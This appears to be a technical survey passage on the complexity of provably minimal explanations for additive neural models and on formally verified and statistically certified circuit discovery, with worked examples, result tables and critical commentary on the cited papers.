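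An additive model's score is a sum of parts that each depend on one feature. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) show in *Additive Models Explained* that the difficulty of explaining such a model depends on which values its features can take. If every feature has a short list of possible values, finding the smallest sufficient explanation takes polynomial time, whatever the parts are. If features can take any value in a continuous range, the problem is coNP-hard when the parts are neural networks or boosted trees, but still easy when they are splines (smooth curves built from polynomials). The distinction assumes P ≠ NP. SHAP is again an exception, since with short lists of values it is easy to compute for a model that outputs a number but #P-hard for one that outputs a class.

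### An algorithm for neural additive models

The theory of additive models led directly to an algorithm. A neural additive model computes a score

F(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ),

where each fᵢ is a small neural network, and predicts one class if the score is at least 0 and the other if not. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, use this structure to compute explanations that are provably the smallest possible. The idea is as follows:

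1. For each feature, use a verifier to bound the most that freeing it could move the score towards the other class.
2. Rank the features by this amount.
3. Free them in order, smallest first, for as long as their total does not exceed the score's distance from 0.

Suppose the score is 10 and freeing each of four features could lower it by 1, 3, 5 and 8. The three smallest amounts add up to 9, so those features can all go free, and the fourth is the whole explanation. No more features can be freed, because all four amounts add up to 17. In an ordinary network the amounts would not simply add up, because the effect of freeing one feature depends on the others.

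The 2026 paper describes the number of queries as logarithmic in the number of features, while Refaeli and colleagues describe the same result as linear in the worst case. The two descriptions probably refer to different steps. Bounding every part takes at least one query per feature, but once the features are in order, a binary search can find where to stop with a logarithmic number of queries. Either way, this is far fewer than the exponential number that known methods may need for a general network.

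This is consistent with the coNP-hardness of the continuous case, because the algorithm leaves the hard computation to the verifier, and any one query could still be slow. In practice, the queries that bound the parts should be manageable, since each involves one small network with one input.

### Bringing interactions back

A neural additive model processes each feature in a separate part, so it cannot represent interactions between features, such as two drugs that are harmless alone but dangerous together. Refaeli and colleagues therefore allow parts that take several features as input, and call the largest number of features in any part the order of the model.

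They prove that for some constant order, finding the smallest sufficient explanation is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, as it is for unrestricted networks. The proof starts from a logical formula made of short clauses joined by "or". Each clause becomes one part of the model, and that part outputs 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. With b = −1/2, the score is positive exactly when at least one clause is true. The model therefore computes the formula, and a problem known to be hard for such formulas is also hard for the model. The theorem doesn't establish that pairs of features are enough to cause this difficulty.

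The paper also states that exponentially many queries are unavoidable in the worst case under "standard complexity assumptions", which it does not name. The usual assumption, that the polynomial hierarchy (the series of complexity classes above NP) does not collapse, rules out a polynomial number of queries, but it does not show that the number must be exponential, because many growth rates lie between polynomial and exponential.

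NP-hardness has the same limit. It rules out polynomial-time algorithms if P ≠ NP, but proving that exponential time is unavoidable requires a stronger assumption.

#### Two cases that stay manageable

The first case uses a stricter definition. A set is *strongly sufficient* if the prediction survives even when each part of the model may choose its own values for the free features. The paper's example has two parts, f₁₂ and f₂₃, which both read x2. The input is (1,0,1), and the candidate explanation fixes x1 and x3:

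| | f₁₂ | f₂₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x2 = 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| x2 = 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The score is 1 for both values of x2, so {x1, x3} is sufficient. It is not strongly sufficient, because strong sufficiency allows x2 to be 0 in f₁₂ and 1 in f₂₃, which gives a total of −4, even though no real input has both values. Strong sufficiency implies ordinary sufficiency, so any explanation that passes the stricter test is correct, but a short, correct explanation can fail it.

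The stricter definition makes the parts independent again. A verifier bounds how far each part could move the score for each choice of its free features, and an optimisation program then picks the fewest features to fix. The program runs once with the optimistic bounds and once with the pessimistic ones. If the two answers have the same size, the pessimistic one is a smallest strongly sufficient explanation. Otherwise, the verifier tightens the bounds and the program runs again. The number of rounds is at most linear in the size of the model.

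In the second case, the features fall into small groups, and features in different groups don't interact. The algorithm merges all the parts within each group. In the example, f₁₂ and f₂₃ become one part that takes all three features as input, so x2 can have only one value at a time. The same method then finds the smallest explanation under the ordinary definition.

Refaeli and colleagues tested both on nine datasets of tabular records, using models with pairwise interactions. They compared them with two versions of the search that frees features one at a time, one in a fixed order and one guided by how sensitive the model is to each feature. Under strong sufficiency, the new method was fastest on eight datasets but gave the smallest average explanation on only four. With small separate groups, it gave the smallest on all nine and was fastest on seven. Four of those nine results are below,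 with size as a percentage of all features:

| Dataset | New method | Fixed order | Guided by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC (credit) | 21.1%, 710 s | 55.2%, 2,991 s | 62.3%, 3,216 s |
| German Credit | 31.3%, 216 s | 66.3%, 3,064 s | 54.8%, 1,620 s |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 19.7%, 40 s | 31.5%, 1,334 s | 23.7%, 168 s |
| California Housing | 15.7%, 50 s | 16.9%, 10 s | 15.8%, 10 s |

On the credit datasets, an explanation guaranteed to be minimal can be less than half as long as one from the fixed-order search. On California Housing, which has few features, the guarantee barely changes the length, and the computation takes five times as long.

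Higher-order interactions improve accuracy but soon make explanations hard to compute. On a dataset of bicycle rentals, accuracy rose from 91.6% with interactions between pairs of features to 93.0% with interactions among four. The method solved every case at orders 2 and 3 but had much more difficulty at order 4, where a group could contain six features.

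## Circuits with proofs of faithfulness

A sufficient explanation identifies the parts of an input that fix a prediction, but it doesn't show what happens inside the network. Mechanistic interpretability studies how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. One of its main tasks is circuit discovery, finding a small part of the network (a circuit) that can produce a given behaviour without the rest. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026), published at the machine learning conference ICLR, uses a verifier to find circuits and prove that they match the network.

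Circuit discovery treats the network as a graph of components. A component may be a single neuron or a convolutional filter (a small pattern detector that slides across an image), depending on how finely the researcher divides the network. To test a candidate circuit, the researcher replaces the activations of all components outside it, which is called patching. The replacement values are usually zero, the component's average activation, or activations recorded on other inputs. The circuit is faithful if the output stays close to that of the full network.

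Most methods run this test on a finite sample of inputs, which proves little about nearby inputs. For example, a ReLU outside the circuit may output zero on every test image, so patching it with zero changes nothing. A slight change to one image could switch that ReLU on in the full network, and the circuit would then lack its contribution. A circuit may also match the network when the other components are set to zero but not when they take values they actually reach, and those components may never have output zero during training.

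### Turning each guarantee into one query

Hadad and colleagues define two guarantees that cover continuous ranges of values. In both, f_G is the output of the full network, f_C is the output of the circuit, and δ is the largest difference the user will accept.

*Input robustness* fixes the patch values and varies the input:

|f_C(z) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ for every input z within a distance ε of a reference input.

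*Patching robustness* fixes the input and varies the patch values:

|f_C(x | α) − f_G(x)| ≤ δ for every reference input x and every α,

where α is any set of activations that the components outside the circuit take on some input in a chosen region.

A verifier normally checks properties of one network, but these conditions compare two. The paper therefore joins the full network to a copy of its circuit and runs the verifier on the combined network.

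For input robustness, the network and the copy receive the same input, and the components outside the circuit stay at their patch values in the copy. The verifier searches the allowed inputs for one on which the two outputs differ by more than δ. If it proves that none exists, the circuit is input-robust.

For patching robustness, the copy receives the reference input x, while the full network receives any input z from the chosen region. The activations of components outside the circuit pass from the full network into the copy, so the copy runs on x with patch values computed from z. The verifier searches for a z that moves the copy's output more than δ away from f_G(x). With a larger joined network, the verifier can check both guarantees in a single query.

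### Four kinds of minimality

The full network is always faithful to itself, so a useful circuit also has to be small. The paper distinguishes four standards of smallness, using a toy network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1. The network combines six components with XOR (written ⊕), which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1:

- v1 = x2
- v2 = v3 = x1
- v4 = v5 = x1 ⊕ x2
- v6 = x2 ⊕ x2, which is always 0

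Equal values cancel under XOR, so v2 cancels v3 and v4 cancels v5, which leaves x2 as the network's output. A circuit is faithful here only if it outputs x2 for all four possible inputs.

| Standard | What it requires of a faithful circuit | The paper's example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some component breaks it | {v1, …, v5} |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | {v1, v2, v3} |
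| Subset-minimal | No smaller circuit inside it is faithful | {v2, v4} |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller faithful circuit exists anywhere | {v1} |

The circuit {v1, v2, v3} is locally minimal because removing any one component changes the output. However, removing v2 and v3 together leaves v1, which is faithful by itself. Nothing can be removed from the circuit {v2, v4} without losing faithfulness, because x1 ⊕ (x1 ⊕ x2) equals x2 and neither component gives x2 alone. It is still twice as large as {v1}.

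The example for quasi-minimality, {v1, …, v5}, is less apt because removing any one of its five components breaks the circuit, which makes it locally minimal too. The full set of six would be a better example. It is quasi-minimal because removing v1 breaks it, but it is not locally minimal because removing v6 does not.

Stronger standards of minimality require more checks. A binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit with a number of checks that grows logarithmically with the number of components. Greedy removal, the same one-at-a-time pass that finds sufficient explanations, takes one check per component. Repeating the pass until no more components can be removed guarantees local minimality, but the number of checks can grow with the square of the number of components.

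Even the repeated version can end with a circuit much larger than the smallest one. In the XOR network, it removes v6 and then stops with five components left, whatever order it follows, although v1 alone would be enough.

### Monotonicity and a lower bound

Greedy removal gets stuck in the XOR network because adding a component to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful. For instance, the circuit {v1} is faithful, but {v1, v2} is not. A test of faithfulness is *monotonic* if every circuit containing a faithful circuit is also faithful.

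When the test is monotonic, one greedy pass always ends at a subset-minimal circuit, because a component that cannot be removed early in the pass cannot be removed later, when fewer others remain. The same reasoning applies to the search for explanations.

Hadad and colleagues prove that their test is monotonic under three conditions. The test must check both guarantees together, the region that supplies patch values must include the region of allowed inputs, and the possible activations must be "closed under concatenation". The last condition means that activations from different inputs can always be combined into a set that some single input produces. Under these conditions, adding a component to the circuit replaces its patch values with a value the test has already covered, so the addition cannot cause a new failure.

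The concatenation condition is very demanding because the activations in one layer determine those in the next, so an early layer's activations on one image and a later layer's on another will usually not match those produced by any single input. A verifier could avoid this problem by letting each outside component vary independently over a range, but that is a stricter test and might require larger circuits. If the test is not monotonic, the final circuit is still provably faithful, but the proof that it is subset-minimal no longer applies.

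Monotonicity also gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit. A *blocking set* is a set of components whose removal breaks every circuit. If the test is monotonic, a set is blocking whenever removing it breaks the full network. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one component from every blocking set, just as a sufficient explanation must share a feature with every contrastive set.

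The algorithm therefore picks the fewest components that include at least one from each blocking set found so far. No faithful circuit can have fewer, so if these components pass the test, they form a smallest possible circuit. If they fail, the algorithm looks for larger blocking sets and tries again. It eventually finds a smallest circuit, though it may have to check exponentially many sets first.

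### Tests on four vision networks

The paper tests the method with α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, on four small networks. Three classify MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and GTSRB traffic signs, respectively. The fourth, TaxiNet, takes images of the runway and estimates a number used to steer a taxiing aircraft. The components are neurons in the MNIST network and filters in the others.

For each network the researchers drew at least 100 batches of three images and searched for one circuit per batch, so each proof covers the surroundings of three images and not a whole class. They compared greedy removal using only the sampled images with greedy removal using the verifier. For the three classifiers, a circuit passed if its score for the correct class stayed within δ of the network's. "Held" below is the share of sampled circuits that the verifier found to be input-robust:

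| Network | Components | Sampled circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 46.5% held, size 16.5, 0.23 s | size 19.2, 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 31 | 19.2% held, size 12.6, 0.31 s | size 15.8, 612 s |
| GTSRB | 48 | 27.6% held, size 28.9, 0.11 s | size 29.6, 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 9.5% held, size 5.8, 0.01 s | size 6.8, 180 s |

All the certified circuits were necessarily robust, because the search removes a component only when the verifier proves that the remaining circuit is robust. The more informative results are that most sampled circuits failed and that certified ones had at most about three more components on average. Finding a certified circuit took about 50 minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with a fraction of a second for a sampled one. The percentages exclude the 1% to 5% of batches on which the verifier ran out of time.

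These results depend on how far the inputs may vary (ε). On MNIST, 46% of sampled circuits stayed faithful at ε = 0.005 and none did at 0.05. Over the same range, certified circuits grew from 14.5 to 28.8 of the network's 31 neurons, and a circuit that large explains very little. On CIFAR-10, nearly 74% of sampled circuits stayed faithful at ε = 0.007. The paper's claim that "even infinitesimal perturbations" break sampled circuits is therefore too strong.

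The results also depend on how faithfulness is measured. In another MNIST test, the predicted class only had to keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up. Sampled circuits averaged 5.2 neurons, and 73% of them met this criterion. Certified circuits averaged 12.0 neurons, more than twice as many.

For patching robustness, the paper compares certified circuits with circuits found by setting the outside components to zero or to their average activations:

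| Network | Zero patching | Average patching | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.4% held, size 65.1 | 33.3% held, size 64.1 | size 65.6, 5,409 s |
| MNIST | 58.0% held, size 20.0 | 55.7% held, size 19.2 | size 17.0, 715 s |
| GTSRB | 38.0% held, size 32.6 | 40.5% held, size 33.4 | size 34.3, 2,907 s |
| TaxiNet | 57.1% held, size 5.8 | 63.3% held, size 5.4 | size 5.4, 176 s |

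Again, all the certified circuits remained faithful. They were about as large as the others, except on MNIST, where they were smaller. On CIFAR-10, every method kept about 65 of the network's 72 filters. Zero patching gave only 16.5 filters on CIFAR-10 in the earlier experiment, so the settings must have differed, and the sizes in the two tables are not comparable.

Another test compared the search algorithms on 50 individual MNIST images, with the verifier checking both guarantees together. Binary search was fastest but left the largest circuits. Greedy removal took longer and found smaller ones, which in some runs reached the lower bound on circuit size. The search for blocking sets, limited to sets of up to three components, was slowest.

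### A statistical guarantee about the data

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness of circuit discovery. Researchers usually define a behaviour by a set of examples, such as photographs of crocodiles, and replacing a few photographs with equally good ones can change the circuit they find. The circuit may then reflect incidental details of the dataset, such as birds in the pictures.

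Their method works with any discovery algorithm:

1. Make many smaller datasets by deleting each example at random with probability p.
2. Run the discovery algorithm on each one.
3. Put a component in the circuit if it appears with probability above a threshold τ, and rule it out if it is absent with probability above τ. Otherwise, make no certified decision about it and leave it out.

With a chosen level of statistical confidence, the certified decisions stay the same after any r insertions, deletions or substitutions in the original dataset, where

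r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋.

For example, p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95 give r = 5. The guarantee holds with high confidence, not certainty, because the method estimates the probabilities from a limited number of runs. Tolerating more edits requires deleting more of the data in each run, and here each run uses only about a tenth of it.

According to Anani and colleagues, the method of Hadad and colleagues certifies that a fixed circuit is faithful when inputs change slightly, whereas Anani's method certifies that the choice of circuit is stable when the dataset changes. Neither guarantee implies the other, because a discovery algorithm could consistently choose the same unfaithful circuit, and a researcher who found a provably faithful circuit could have found a different one by starting from three different images.

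The statistical method needs no verifier, so it applies to much larger networks. Anani and colleagues tested it on ResNet-101, an image network with 101 layers, and on GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones on images unlike those used to find the circuits, and they had up to 41% fewer neurons.

### Safety and scale

Hadad and colleagues briefly argue that guarantees are "essential" because researchers use circuit discovery for AI safety and small changes can make a circuit unfaithful. This is reasonable if someone relies on a circuit to predict what a model will do on new inputs, since a proof of faithfulness would support that prediction within the certified region. The proof would not establish what the components compute or whether the behaviour is safe, and the experiments do not include a safety audit.

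The main limit, which the paper acknowledges, is again that verifiers cannot yet handle the leading models. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, remain a major challenge.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks towards research likely to help with safety within 18 months.
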